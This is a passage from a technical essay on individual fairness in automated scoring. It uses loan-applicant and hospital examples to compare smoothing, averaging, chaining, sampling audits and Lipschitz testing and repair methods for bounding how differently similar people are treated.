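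Some kinds of noise make random sampling unnecessary. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) adds uniform noise between −λ and λ to each feature and proves a Lipschitz constant of 1/(2λ), where the distance between two people is the sum of the absolute differences in their features. The proof adds up, over all features, the chance that the noise separates the two people. This sum doesn't require the noise in different features to be independent, so the method links the noise across features in a way that leaves few enough cases for a computer to average over all of them.

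### Invented people and real people

Yeom and Fredrikson average the model's scores for people who may not exist, whereas the similarity-graph methods average the scores of real people. This simplifies the proof, because the weights in each person's average have the same shape and only their centre moves. The guarantee also covers every future applicant, because it doesn't depend on a list of people.

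The method needs access to the model, though, and a metric built from differences in features, so yes-or-no judgements about who is similar would not be enough. Some of the invented people also make no sense, because noise can give a defendant a fractional number of previous convictions or partial membership of a category.

If the metric gives a feature zero weight, as it would an applicant's name, the recipe requires infinitely wide noise. A lender can instead remove the feature, or replace everyone's value with a random draw from the same distribution, so that people who differ only in that feature get identical averages. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) randomizes sensitive features during training. It starts from a provably fair network and proves that, with suitable randomization, training adds no bias. This avoids a computationally demanding check of the finished model, and test results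 on six benchmark tasks were consistent with the proof.

### Smoothing over real people with exponential weights

Averages over real people can also satisfy a global bound. The exponential mechanism of Dwork and colleagues matches person x with a randomly chosen person y from a list, with probability

exp(−d(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ exp(−d(x, y)), summed over everyone on the list.

If x then gets the decision the original classifier would give y, x's chance of approval is the weighted average of everyone's scores. The mechanism therefore smooths the scores, giving everyone on the list some weight and people closer to x more weight.

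With these weights, the probabilities for two people at distance d can in general differ by a factor of up to exp(2d). Moving from one person to the other changes each term exp(−d(x, y)) by a factor of up to exp(d), and it can change the total Z(x) by the same factor in the opposite direction. Dwork and colleagues state that the weights satisfy the log-ratio version of the Lipschitz condition, which would limit the difference to a factor of exp(d), but their exponent is too small by a factor of 2.

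The ratio comes close to this limit when many people are on one side of the pair. Place 1,000 people at position 0 on a line, x at 0.1 and x' at 0.6, so that d(x, x') = 0.5. The probability of a match with x' is 0.00182 for x' and 0.00067 for x. The ratio is 2.715, far above exp(0.5) = 1.649 and just below exp(1) = 2.718. Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, explain that the usual definition of the exponential mechanism includes a factor of two to allow for changes in the total weight. Using exp(−d/2) as the weight therefore keeps the ratio within exp(d).

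The bound on ordinary score differences survives without any repair. As Dong and colleagues show, the logarithms of the probability ratios between two people must all fit in a window of width 2d that contains zero. The total variation distance is largest when the window is centred on zero, and it is then

(e^d − 1) / (e^d + 1),

which is at most d/2. Two people alone on the list reach this value exactly. Weights of exp(−d) therefore guarantee a global constant of ½, twice as strict as the 2011 condition, and weights of exp(−2L · d) guarantee a constant of L.

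For L = 2, the weights are exp(−4d), and the six loan applicants get scores of 0.12, 0.16, 0.40, 0.60, 0.84 and 0.88. The global Lipschitz constant is 1.97. Two people at distance zero always get the same score because their weights are identical. The proof also works for someone who is not on the list, provided the list stays fixed and the metric satisfies the triangle inequality.

With many features, this method can leave scores almost unchanged. For example, if 100,000 people have 100 features that vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, weights of exp(−4d) put almost 99% of the weight in each person's average on that person's own score. The bound still holds, because at L = 2 it restricts only pairs less than 0.5 apart, and the list almost certainly contains none. Averaging over invented people with Gaussian noise would mix scores over distances of about 2.0 so that the bound also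 covered people who are not on the list.

### How far the exponential mechanism moves people

Dwork and colleagues also measured the exponential mechanism's loss by the average distance between a person and the person whose decision they receive. The loss depends on how crowded the metric can get, which they describe by its doubling dimension. This is the smallest k for which 2ᵏ balls of radius R/2 can cover any ball of radius R. A line has doubling dimension 1, since two intervals half as long cover any interval. The doubling dimension of ordinary m-dimensional space grows in proportion to m.

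For a fixed doubling dimension, the average distance stays below a fixed limit however many people are on the list, as long as some minimum distance separates everyone. The number of people within distance r of a typical person grows no faster than a power of r, while their weights shrink exponentially, so distant people contribute little. But the limit grows very fast with the dimension. It has the form

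1 + 2^O(k) · (k' + 2)!,

where k' is at most a constant times k, and O(k) stands for another quantity of that kind. Halving the exponent to repair the log-ratio statement changes the constants but leaves this form intact.

They also proved that some loss is unavoidable. For every k ≥ 2 there are metrics with doubling dimension proportional to k for which any method satisfying the log-ratio condition moves people by at least k/100 on average. In the proof, about 4ᵏ people lie within distance k of a person x but at least k/2 from each other. If the method moved people less than this on average, many of them would have at least an even chance of being matched close to themselves. The log-ratio condition would then give x a probability of at least ½e^(−k) of being matched close to each of those people. For large k these probabilities would add up to more than 1.

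The two results are far apart, since one grows in proportion to k and the other faster than exponentially. Dwork and colleagues left open whether a better proof could improve the upper limit. The lower limit does not carry over to ordinary score differences, because total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the condition does not constrain how people as far apart as k are treated.

### Jumps in nearest-neighbour averages

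Many practical methods use averages that fail the total variation test. An average over the k nearest people gives each a weight of 1/k. A slight change in a person's features can replace one neighbour with another, which shifts 1/k of the weight at once. If the two neighbours have scores of 0 and 1, the average jumps by 1/k, however small the change in features.

The loan example shows this with five neighbours, as in AIF360. Suppose two newcomers have qualifications of 0.499 and 0.501. They share four of their five nearest neighbours, the applicants at 0.20, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.80. The fifth is the refused applicant at 0.10 for the first newcomer and the approved applicant at 0.90 for the second. Their averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the difference in scores is 100 times the distance between them. This ratio grows without limit as the newcomers approach 0.5 from opposite sides, so no finite Lipschitz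 constant holds for all possible applicants.

Several neighbours can also change at once. If k refused people share one qualification and k approved people share another, two newcomers on either side of the midpoint have no neighbours in common. Their averages are 0 and 1, so averaging does not reduce the difference between their outcomes.

A fixed radius has the same weakness when the average covers only real people, because it includes someone just inside the radius and excludes someone just outside. The ball of invented people avoids this because only a small share of its weight lies near the edge. Letting the weights fall smoothly to zero at the edge would remove the jump, as long as nobody's total weight also came close to zero. The thresholded Gaussian weights of Petersen and colleagues do not do this, because their settings kept every link's weight above 0.9 up to the threshold.

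Keeping a fixed share of each person's original score also rules out a finite Lipschitz constant. If a tenth of every new score comes from the person's old score, and everyone else's contribution changes smoothly, a classifier that jumps from 0 to 1 will still jump by 0.1. Laplacian smoothing keeps a share of the old score, so it can leave a gap between the scores of people who are almost identical.

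### When averaging makes scores steeper

Averaging can raise the global Lipschitz constant even when the original scores change gradually. For example, if four people have qualifications of 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70, and each person's score equals their qualification, the constant is 1. Suppose each score is then replaced by the average over everyone within 0.15. The person at 0.45 has a neighbour at 0.30 but none at 0.70, so their score falls to 0.433. The score of the person at 0.55 rises to 0.567 for the opposite reason. Their scores now differ by 0.133 while their qualifications differ by only 0.1, so the constant rises to 1.33.

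The total variation lemma cannot detect this, because it looks for the worst possible classifier and ignores how smooth the actual scores are. A different distance between weights takes smoothness into account. Imagine x's weights as piles of sand on the people x averages over. The transportation distance T(x, y) is the smallest amount of work, measured as weight times distance, that turns x's piles into y's piles. Ollivier, in *Ricci curvature of Markov chains on metric spaces*, defines the curvature between x and y as

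κ(x, y) = 1 − T(x, y) / d(x, y).

Curvature is positive when the two sets of weights are closer together than the two people are, and negative when they are further apart. The name comes from geometry, where small balls around two nearby points on a sphere are closer together on average than the points themselves.

Ollivier proves that averaging multiplies the Lipschitz constant of every possible score by at most 1 − κ if and only if the curvature is at least κ for every pair. The curvature condition is sufficient because, if scores have Lipschitz constant L, moving a small amount of weight changes the average by at most L times the weight times the distance moved, so the averages for x and y differ by at most L · T(x, y). The condition is also necessary because, by a duality theorem, some score with constant 1 has averages for x and y that differ by exactly T(x, y).

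The weights for the people at 0.45 and 0.55 differ only in one third, which lies at 0.30 for the first person and at 0.70 for the second. Moving that third a distance of 0.4 takes 0.133 units of work. The people are 0.1 apart, so the curvature is −0.33 and the constant can grow by a factor of 1.33, which is how much it grew.

The averaging used for the six loan applicants also has negative curvature. With a radius of 0.15, the applicant at 0.20 averages over 0.10 and 0.20, while the applicant at 0.45 averages over 0.45 and 0.55. The transportation distance is 0.35 and the applicants are 0.25 apart, so the curvature is −0.4. These weights reduced the Lipschitz constant from 10 to 2 for the cut-off, but they would raise it from 1 to 1.4 for a lender that already used qualifications as scores.

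Noise with the same distribution for everybody has zero curvature, because shifting x's weights by the difference between x and y gives y's weights. Averaging over it therefore never makes scores steeper, and the averaged scores satisfy both the original Lipschitz bound and the one from the total variation lemma. Averaging can also leave the steepness unchanged, since a score that rises in a straight line keeps its slope, apart from any effect of clipping it to the range from 0 to 1.

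Curvature also suggests a way to repair an average over real people. Ollivier shows that the curvature of a mixture of two averages is at least the weighted average of their curvatures. An average that is the same for everyone has curvature 1. Giving a quarter of the weight to the overall average score and three quarters to the neighbourhood average would therefore raise the lowest curvature in the four-person example from −0.33 to 0, so averaging could not make any score steeper. However, a quarter of each person's score would then be the same for everyone.

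### Repeated averaging

Whatever the initial scores, further rounds of averaging eventually even them out within each group of people connected by a chain of links. In the four-person example, the global constant rises in the first round and then falls toward zero.

| Qualification | Original score | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.404 | 0.431 | 0.492 |
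| 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.468 | 0.497 |
| 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.567 | 0.542 | 0.532 | 0.503 |
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.625 | 0.596 | 0.569 | 0.508 |
| Global constant | 1 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.07 |

Graph neural networks also average repeatedly over linked items. *Over-smoothing Effect of Graph Convolutional Networks* (2022) notes that after many rounds the items in a connected component become indistinguishable, an effect researchers call oversmoothing. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) shows that the differences between items shrink exponentially under suitable conditions. In the four-person example, each later round multiplies the remaining differences by about 0.73.

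If links have the same weight in both directions, the common score is an average of the original scores, weighted by each person's total link weight. People with many neighbours therefore have more influence on it than people with few. Without links from people to themselves, two people linked only to each other would swap scores in every round and never reach a common score.

A score that is the same for everyone is useless to a lender, but a few rounds of averaging can help. *Not too little, not too much* (2022) studies a model in which similar items are more likely to be linked. It finds that the first rounds of averaging bring items with the same label closer together, which improves predictions, and that further rounds erase the differences between labels. A lender would have to choose the number of rounds by checking both the score's accuracy and its Lipschitz constant, since the constant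 can rise before it falls.

Repeating the averaging cannot reduce differences between groups that have no links between them. At radius 0.15, the six loan applicants form three separate pairs, so further rounds leave their averaged scores unchanged. The global Lipschitz constant stays at 2, and a lender that needs L = 1 cannot reach it by averaging over the same neighbours again.

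## When bounds on nearby pairs add up to a bound on all pairs

A bound on nearby pairs also limits distant pairs if a chain of possible people connects them in short steps. Suppose applicants differ only in a single qualification, which can take any value between 0 and 1, and their scores satisfy the Lipschitz bound with L = 2 whenever they are within 0.15 of each other. The bound doesn't apply directly to applicants at 0.20 and 0.65, but three steps of 0.15 connect them, and the score can change by at most 0.3 on each step. Their scores therefore differ by at most 0.9, which is the same limit the global bound sets at a distance of 0.45.

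More generally, take any chain of people z₀, z₁, …, zₖ that starts at x, ends at y and has no step longer than r. Then

|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ Σ |s(zᵢ) − s(zᵢ₊₁)| ≤ L · Σ d(zᵢ, zᵢ₊₁).

If the chain follows a straight line and d is straight-line distance, the steps add up to d(x, y), so the distant pair satisfies the bound with the same L. *A Metric Approach to Elastic Reformations* (2012) gives this result for convex sets, which contain the line segment between any two of their points. The radius can be tiny and vary from person to person, because a finite number of neighbourhoods always covers the segment.

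In *Infinitesimally Lipschitz functions on metric spaces*, Durand and Jaramillo (2009) prove a version for curves. The scores of x and y differ by at most L times the length of any curve of possible people that joins them. If every pair is joined by a curve at most C times as long as the direct distance between them, the global constant is at most C · L.

### Chains on a similarity graph

In a finite dataset, a path through the similarity graph takes the place of the curve. If the bound holds on every link, two people's scores differ by at most L times the length of the shortest path between them. The stretch of a pair is this path length divided by the direct distance, so the global constant is at most L times the largest stretch.

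The bounds on links alone can't guarantee a tighter bound than L times the path length, capped at 1. Suppose person x has a score of 0 and everyone else has a score of L times their path length from x, capped at 1. The path lengths of two linked people differ by at most the length of their link, so every link satisfies its bound. But the score of a person at the end of a long path still differs from x's by L times the path length, up to the cap.

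Chaining also works with yes-or-no judgements of similarity. If the scores of every pair of people an annotator calls similar differ by at most 0.05, then the scores of two people connected by a chain of four such pairs differ by at most 0.2.

The argument assumes that the metric satisfies the triangle inequality. Without it, a chain of nearby pairs can be shorter than the direct distance between its ends, and the bounds on those pairs then limit the distant pair more tightly than its own bound does. For example, if distance is the squared difference in qualification, two applicants whose qualifications differ by 0.5 are at distance 0.25, but ten equal steps between them add up to only 0.025. If qualification can take any value, shorter steps bring the total arbitrarily close to zero, so only a constant score satisfies the bound.

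### Gaps between clusters

When people differ on a single scale, any connected graph has a stretch of 1, because a path can go from one person to another without doubling back. An auditor then has to check only successive people, which for the six loan applicants means five pairs instead of fifteen. But the radius must be at least as large as the largest gap between successive people, which is 0.25 for these applicants. At a radius of 0.15, they split into three groups of two, with no chain connecting the groups.

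The Laplacian penalty with λ = 4.5 lowered the local constant at that radius to 1. But the smoothed score rises by 0.45 between the applicants at 0.20 and 0.45, a distance of 0.25, so the global constant is 1.8.

| λ | Scores of the middle couple | Local constant at radius 0.15 | Global constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0.42 and 0.58 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
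| 4.5 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Very large | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 2 |

Past λ = 2.5, more smoothing raises the global constant. It pulls the middle couple's scores together and therefore away from those of the neighbouring couples, and there are no links between couples to limit this. No λ can bring the global constant below 1.67, because the applicants at 0.20 and 0.80 are only 0.6 apart and keep their scores of 0 and 1.

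### Curved populations and capped distances

Two similar people can be far apart along every path in a connected graph. Suppose the possible people lie along an arc of length 2, bent almost into a circle so that its ends are 0.1 apart, and the score rises steadily from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. At radius 0.05, every pair of neighbours has a ratio of about 0.5, but the two ends have a ratio of 1/0.1, so the global constant is 10. The stretch between the ends is 2/0.1 = 20, which accounts for the whole increase from 0.5 to 10.

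Ordinary careers could produce this shape. New graduates and pensioners have low incomes and small debts, while people in mid-career have high incomes and large mortgages. If the metric compares only income and debt, a graduate and a pensioner are similar, but the chain of small steps between them runs through people in mid-career. A lender could approve one and refuse the other without a sharp change anywhere along the chain.

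The metric can cause the same problem even if the population has no bends. Suppose a regulator sets the distance equal to the difference in qualification but caps it at 0.3, treating all larger differences as equally large. A score equal to the qualification then has a local constant of 1 at radius 0.15. But applicants with qualifications of 0 and 1 are only 0.3 apart, while their scores differ by 1, so the global constant is 3.33. Durand and Jaramillo construct an extreme case, a line divided into intervals on which distances flatten out earlier and earlier. Their function has a slope of 1 at every point but no finite global constant.

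They also describe a curve whose two sides meet at a sharp tip, and a function on it with a slope of at most 1 at every point. Two points 0.002 apart on opposite sides have values that differ by 0.02, which is 10 times the distance between them, and this ratio grows without limit closer to the tip. The function passes any test that lets the neighbourhoods shrink to nothing, but it fails at every fixed radius because some pairs within that radius always break the bound.

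### A ceiling of 1/r

*On real-valued functions of Lipschitz type* (2024) calls a function "Lipschitz in the small" if a single Lipschitz constant holds for all pairs within some fixed distance of each other, and notes that some of these functions have no global constant. Such a function always has a global constant if its scores lie between 0 and 1. If the constant L holds for all pairs within distance r, the global constant is at most the larger of L and 1/r.

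The proof has two cases. A pair within r has a ratio of at most L by assumption. A pair more than r apart has scores that differ by at most 1, so its ratio is below 1/r.

With r = 0.15 the ceiling is 6.67, well above the 1.8 that the six loan applicants reached at λ = 4.5. The arc has a ceiling of 20 and a global constant of 10. For a known list of people, an auditor can replace r with the smallest distance between two people that is greater than r. That distance is 0.25 for the loan applicants, so their ceiling is 4.

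Supporters of the local view can point out that a pair at distance d > r can exceed its limit by at most 1 − L · d, which shrinks as d grows and reaches zero at d = 1/L. Dropping the constraints on pairs beyond r therefore matters only for pairs between r and 1/L apart. With L = 2 and r = 0.15, those are eight of the fifteen pairs of loan applicants. If r is instead 0.5 or more, the local and global bounds are the same requirement.

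The ceiling on the global constant is very weak when the radius is small. At r = 0.01 it allows a global constant of 100, ten times that of the lender's original cut-off. At r = 0.05 no two of the six applicants are neighbours, so every possible set of scores has a local constant of 0. A local guarantee with a radius far below 1/L therefore needs separate evidence that chains of neighbours connect the population and that these chains are not much longer than the direct distances between their ends.

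The ceiling also requires scores with a limited range, so it does not apply to log-odds. In the sentiment experiment described earlier, the smoothed scores broke the bound with L = 2.25 mostly for pairs of words at least 6 apart. Those violations were possible only because the scores could differ by more than 2.25 × 6 = 13.5.

### How large the radius must be

For a random sample, we can estimate the radius at which the similarity graph becomes connected. Suppose n people have m features that vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. Ignoring the edges of this cube, another person falls within r of a given person with probability V(m) · rᵐ, where V(m) is again the volume of a ball of radius 1. The expected number of people with no neighbours is then about

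n · exp(−n · V(m) · rᵐ),

which falls below 1 once n · V(m) · rᵐ exceeds ln n. With two or more features, isolated people are the last obstacle to a connected graph in a large sample, so the required radius is about (ln n / (n · V(m)))^(1/m). With one feature, the radius has to cover the largest gap, which is about (ln n)/n.

| Features | Radius for 1,000 people | Radius for 1,000,000 people | Average distance between two people |
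|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.00001 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.27 |

Halving the radius takes roughly 2ᵐ times as many people, or about a thousand times as many with ten features. The actual radii are larger than these, especially with many features, because people near the edges of the cube have fewer neighbours.

With ten features and 1,000 people, a connected graph needs a radius of at least 0.55. But at L = 2 the global bound restricts only pairs less than 0.5 apart, so a local check at that radius already covers all of them and chaining adds nothing. Real records usually have fewer independent dimensions than features, which reduces the radius needed, but they also have clusters and outliers, which increase it. In the WHAS data that Zhao and Ng used, about a quarter of the patients had no neighbours.

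A connected graph can still have long detours, so the radius has to be larger again to keep the stretch low. Suppose every point on the straight line between two people has a real person within η of it, and r is greater than 2η. Place stops along the line at most r − 2η apart and move each one to the nearest real person. No step is then longer than r, and each moved stop adds at most 2η to the path, so the stretch is less than

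r / (r − 2η).

A radius of ten times η keeps the stretch below 1.25, so a local bound of 2 gives a global bound of at most 2.5. As the sample grows, η shrinks at about the same rate as the radii in the table. For 1,000 people with two features, ten times η is about 0.5, which is again the largest distance at which the global bound has any effect when L = 2. For a million people, it is a few hundredths, so chaining saves a great deal of checking.

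### Verdicts that depend on the tolerance

The choice of radius can reverse a comparison between two classifiers. At radius 0.15, the local constant is 0 for very strong smoothing and 1 for λ = 4.5, so very strong smoothing looks better. At radius 0.25, it looks worse because the constants are 2 and 1.8.

In *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, Ding, Song and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in models that make several predictions from one record, such as a hospital patient's risk of death and length of stay. They drew random pairs of patients, compared one patient's score on one task with the other's score on another task, and calculated the average amount by which these gaps exceeded a tolerance δ. Unlike a neighbourhood radius, δ limits differences in scores, but an auditor has to choose it in much the same way.

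Developers often derive the tolerance from distances inside the model they are testing, so a model that spreads out its internal representations gets a looser test. On MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, tolerances derived this way ranged from 0.275 to 0.416 across four training methods. On eICU, a database of intensive care records, a method called CATS ranked last of seven when each method had its own tolerance and first when all of them had a tolerance of 0.06. Its first place is uncertain, because its average excess was 0.300 and the next method's was 0.307, with only three runs each.

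Ding and colleagues prove that the average excess changes by no more than the tolerance does. Two methods can therefore swap ranks only if the gap between them under the shared tolerance is no larger than the combined shift in their tolerances. The level of the shared tolerance had little effect on the ranking. On MIMIC-III, raising it from 0.15 to 0.45 changed the order of only two adjacent methods out of seven.

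They recommend fixing the tolerance in advance and using it for every method. It makes sense to fix the radius the same way, and to use a metric that does not come from the model under test. A fixed tolerance makes the comparison consistent, but their audit never uses the distance between the two patients, so it cannot show whether similar patients get similar scores.

### What a sample reveals about the global constant

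An auditor who has exact scores for everyone on a finite list can calculate that list's global constant. For a wider population, the largest ratio in a sample is only a lower bound on the constant, since an unseen pair may have a larger ratio. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that, for functions in general, no upper bound is possible while some points remain unsampled. To get an upper bound, the auditor has to know how the lender built the score, such as what noise the lender averaged over.

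*Functions with average smoothness* (2020) observes that one pair can make the largest ratio arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else, which makes that ratio hard to find. Suppose a lender treats one person in a town of 10,000 very differently from a near-identical neighbour. An auditor who samples 100 people and checks all 4,950 pairs has a 1% chance of including that person, and a smaller chance of including the neighbour too.

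Smooth scores are easier, because a steep slope at one point extends to the points around it. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the chance that n random samples miss the true constant by more than a margin δ. In the notation used here, the chance is at most

3 exp(−nκδ^(2m−1)),

where κ depends on the number of features m. Under this guarantee, halving the margin takes twice as many samples with one feature, 512 times as many with five and more than 500,000 times as many with ten. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, proved lower limits on the number of samples that any method needs, with and without noise. They also gave a method based on least squares that matches those limits when the data are exact or the noise is Gaussian.

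Noise can push the observed ratio above the true constant. If an auditor estimates each score from 10,000 random decisions, scores near 0.5 have a standard error of 0.005. For two people 0.001 apart with identical true scores, the observed ratio would then typically be about 7. The auditor can avoid mistaking this for a violation by using a lower confidence bound, which stays below the true constant with a chosen probability.

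Pérez-Peralta and colleagues call a model individually fair if the 99th percentile of its ratios is at most 1. This test ignores the largest 1% of ratios, so passing it does not establish the global bound.

### Testing without checking every pair

Calculating the constant from a program's code is no easier. In *Testing and Reconstruction of Lipschitz Functions with Applications to Data Privacy*, Jha and Raskhodnikova (2011) point out that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program satisfies a given Lipschitz bound. The problem is NP-hard even when the set of inputs is finite and the program is a logic circuit, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

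They therefore studied a weaker test, which must accept every score that satisfies the bound and usually reject one that could satisfy it only if at least a share ε of people were given new values. Suppose d yes-or-no facts describe each person, and the distance between two people is the number of facts on which they differ. Changing one fact at a time connects any two people by a path of stretch 1, so it is enough to check the pairs that differ in one fact. With twenty facts, there are about a million possible people and 550 billion pairs, but only 10.5 million of those pairs differ in a single fact.

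The tester checks a random selection of these pairs. The difficult part of the proof is showing that a score far from satisfying the bound must violate it for many single-fact pairs, so that a random check finds one. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (Lange, Linder and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of lookups as proportional to d/ε, which is 400 for d = 20 facts and ε = 0.05, up to a constant factor.

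On a single scale, a random check of neighbouring pairs can miss a large violation. Suppose qualification has 1,000 levels, the lender approves the top 500, and the bound lets the score change by 0.002 per level. Only one of the 999 neighbouring pairs breaks the bound, so a random check will probably miss it. Yet about half of the scores would have to change, because the bound requires 500 levels to go from 0 to 1. Jha and Raskhodnikova instead check pairs at many distances, chosen so that a chain of at most two pairs connects any two levels. If two distant levels break the bound, at least one pair in the chain between them must break it too. Their test needs on the order of (log n)/ε lookups for n levels.

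These tests count every combination of facts equally, including combinations that nobody has. The number of lookups stays small if each fact varies independently in the population, but facts about real applicants, such as income and home ownership, rarely do. For an arbitrary population, Lange and colleagues proved that the number of lookups must grow exponentially with d. A lender can also pass the test when the fraction of people who still need new scores is just below ε.

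### Repairing a score

Jha and Raskhodnikova also use averaging to repair scores, but only where a pair breaks the bound. They take one fact at a time, find the pairs that differ only in that fact and whose scores are too far apart, and move the two scores toward each other until the gap satisfies the bound. A repair for one fact does not undo the repairs for earlier ones, because each new score is a weighted average of the pair's old scores, so changing an earlier fact changes the new score by no more than it could change the old ones. After one pass through all the facts, every pair that differs in one fact satisfies the bound, and by chaining, so does every other pair.

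For example, suppose a lender approves only applicants who have both a steady job and a clean payment record, and the bound lets two applicants' chances of approval differ by at most 0.4 for each fact on which they differ. Adjusting the pairs that differ only in job first raises the chance to 0.3 for applicants with only a clean record and lowers it to 0.7 for those with both. Adjusting the pairs that differ only in payment record then raises the chance to 0.15 for applicants with only a job and lowers it to 0.55 for those with both. All pairs now satisfy the bound, but applicants with only a clean record have twice the chance of those with only a job. Making the adjustments in the opposite order would reverse this.

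A full repair also has to score every possible person, which is impossible when people are described by many features. A local filter instead repairs one person's score at a time, looking up a limited number of original scores. Its answers must together form one score that satisfies the bound, and it must leave an already compliant score unchanged. Jha and Raskhodnikova designed such filters for data privacy, where a database owner cannot trust a client's claim about how sensitive a query is. For d features with n levels each, their filter takes on the order of (log n + 1)^d lookups. With 1,000 levels and base-2 logarithms, that means about 11 lookups for one feature, 160,000 for five and 26 billion for ten.

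Awasthi, Jha and colleagues (2014), in *Limitations of Local Filters of Lipschitz and Monotone Functions*, proved that the filter's work must grow exponentially in d when scores have no limit. Lange and colleagues avoided this by assuming that scores lie between 0 and r, in units where the bound allows a change of 1 per step. For a fairness score, r is 1/L, and no pair more than 1/L steps apart can break the bound, so the filter only has to search within 1/L steps of a person. Its work grows like d raised to a power proportional to 1/L, times a power of log n. Lange and colleagues also proved that a power of roughly this size is necessary, so repair takes much more work under a stricter bound.

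This filter selects pairs that break the bound, with no person in more than one pair, until it can add no more. It discards both scores in each pair and replaces them using a Lipschitz extension like McShane's. At least one score in each pair had to change, so the filter changes at most twice as many scores as necessary. For the six loan applicants at L = 2, selecting the pair at 0.45 and 0.55 changes two scores, which is the minimum. Selecting 0.20 with 0.55 and 0.45 with 0.80 can change up to four scores.

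A second filter by the same researchers limits the total size of the changes instead of their number. In each round, it pairs up people whose score difference exceeds the bound by more than two thirds of the current maximum excess, and moves each score toward the other by a third of that maximum. The maximum excess falls by a third per round, so twelve rounds reduce it from 1 to below 0.01. In the loan example, the first round moves the middle scores from 0 and 1 to 0.27 and 0.73, closer to the projection's 0.4 and 0.6. Unlike Laplacian smoothing, the method can pair people at any distance, and it stops once the bound holds to within a small margin.

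*Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* (2025) describes a filter that looks up only subsets of the input. If we treat a person's record as the set of facts that are true of them, the filter deletes up to 1/L facts and scores what remains. For a person with twenty facts and L = 0.2, it would score 21,700 records. A lender could run its model that many times for one applicant, although many of the reduced records would not match any real person.

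## Whether a low average can hide badly treated pairs

A Lipschitz bound limits how steeply a score can change between any two people, while most smoothing methods limit an average over the population. That average can be low even if the score changes very steeply where there are few people. Suppose people differ on a single scale, and the density at a point is the share of the population per unit of that scale. If a score climbs from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01 where the density is 0.001, its slope there is 100. This adds 100² × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the mean squared slope. A score that climbs from 0 to 1 over a width of 1, where the density is 1, has slope 1 and adds 1. The steeper score therefore has a mean squared slope ten times smaller, although its Lipschitz constant is 100 times larger.

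A low average limits how many people are near a steep change, but not how differently the score treats those people. If the mean squared slope is V, at most a share V/L² of people can be at points where the slope is L or more. With V = 0.1 and L = 100, that share is one in 100,000, which is exactly the share of people in the narrow strip. Two people at opposite ends of the strip are only 0.01 apart, but one is certain to get a loan and the other has no chance.

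### Steep changes where few people are

In large samples, both versions of the Laplacian penalty become averages over the population, but the unnormalized version multiplies by the density a second time. With this extra weighting, the jump counts for only 0.0001, while the ramp still counts for 1. Petersen and colleagues point out that the density-weighted average, divided by the lowest density anywhere, is still an upper bound on the plain average. In this example, the division makes the bound 1,000 times looser.

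Nadler, Srebro and Zhou, in *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian*, worked out how scores change under the unnormalized penalty when people differ on a single scale. If the scores at two points are fixed, the penalty is smallest when the slope of the score between them is inversely proportional to the square of the density of people.

Suppose qualification runs from 0 to 1, and the weakest applicant must score 0 and the strongest 1. The middle tenth of the scale has a tenth of the density elsewhere, so it contains about 1% of applicants. The scoring function that minimizes the penalty is 100 times as steep in the middle tenth as outside it, and 92% of the rise from 0 to 1 happens there. Under the normalized penalty, the slope is inversely proportional to the density itself, and 53% of the rise still happens in the middle tenth.

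That 1% could be a minority, such as recent immigrants whose short credit histories place them between two large clusters of applicants. A model that minimizes the penalty would then approve some of them and refuse others with similar records, while giving nearly the same score to applicants within each large cluster.

### Spikes with two or more features

With one feature, a very narrow jump is expensive even in a sparse region, because its cost is inversely proportional to its width. With more features this protection disappears. Nadler and colleagues consider a score that is 0 for one person, rises steadily with distance from that person, and is 1 for everyone farther away than ε. The slope inside this spike is 1/ε, so the squared slope is 1/ε². With m features, the volume of the spike is V(m) · εᵐ, where V(m) is again the volume of a ball of radius 1. If the density is 1, the spike adds

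V(m) · ε^(m−2)

to the penalty. With three features, a spike of radius 0.01 costs 0.042 and one of radius 0.001 costs 0.0042, even though the second is ten times as steep. With two features this cost is the same for every radius, but a spike with a logarithmic shape brings it slowly toward zero.

Nadler and colleagues studied semi-supervised learning, where the true answer is known for only a few people and the penalty is used to extend it to everyone else. A lender is in this position if it knows whether a handful of past borrowers repaid and wants scores for thousands of new applicants. As the number of applicants grows, the best scores under the penalty become almost the same for everyone, except for a spike at each past borrower. In one simulation, 3,000 points formed two clusters, one for each answer, and the method received the answers for four of them. The scores were nearly flat,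 and a cut-off halfway between the two answers misclassified 45% of the points.

This happens because a person's score on a similarity graph equals the chance that a random walk between similar people, starting from that person, reaches a past borrower who repaid before one who defaulted. With many applicants, the walk takes so many steps before reaching any past borrower that its starting point no longer affects the score.

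Fairness smoothing usually starts from an original score for every person, so it doesn't collapse in this way. It also tends to flatten narrow spikes. Suppose a lender minimizes the average squared change in scores plus c times the mean squared slope. Flattening the three-feature spike of radius 0.01 changes the scores of about four people in a million, so it adds at most 0.000004 to the first term. It removes 0.042c from the second, which lowers the sum whenever c exceeds 0.0001. The danger is greater when an auditor treats a low penalty as evidence of fair treatment, because a spike affecting one person barely changes the penalty.

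### Raising the exponent

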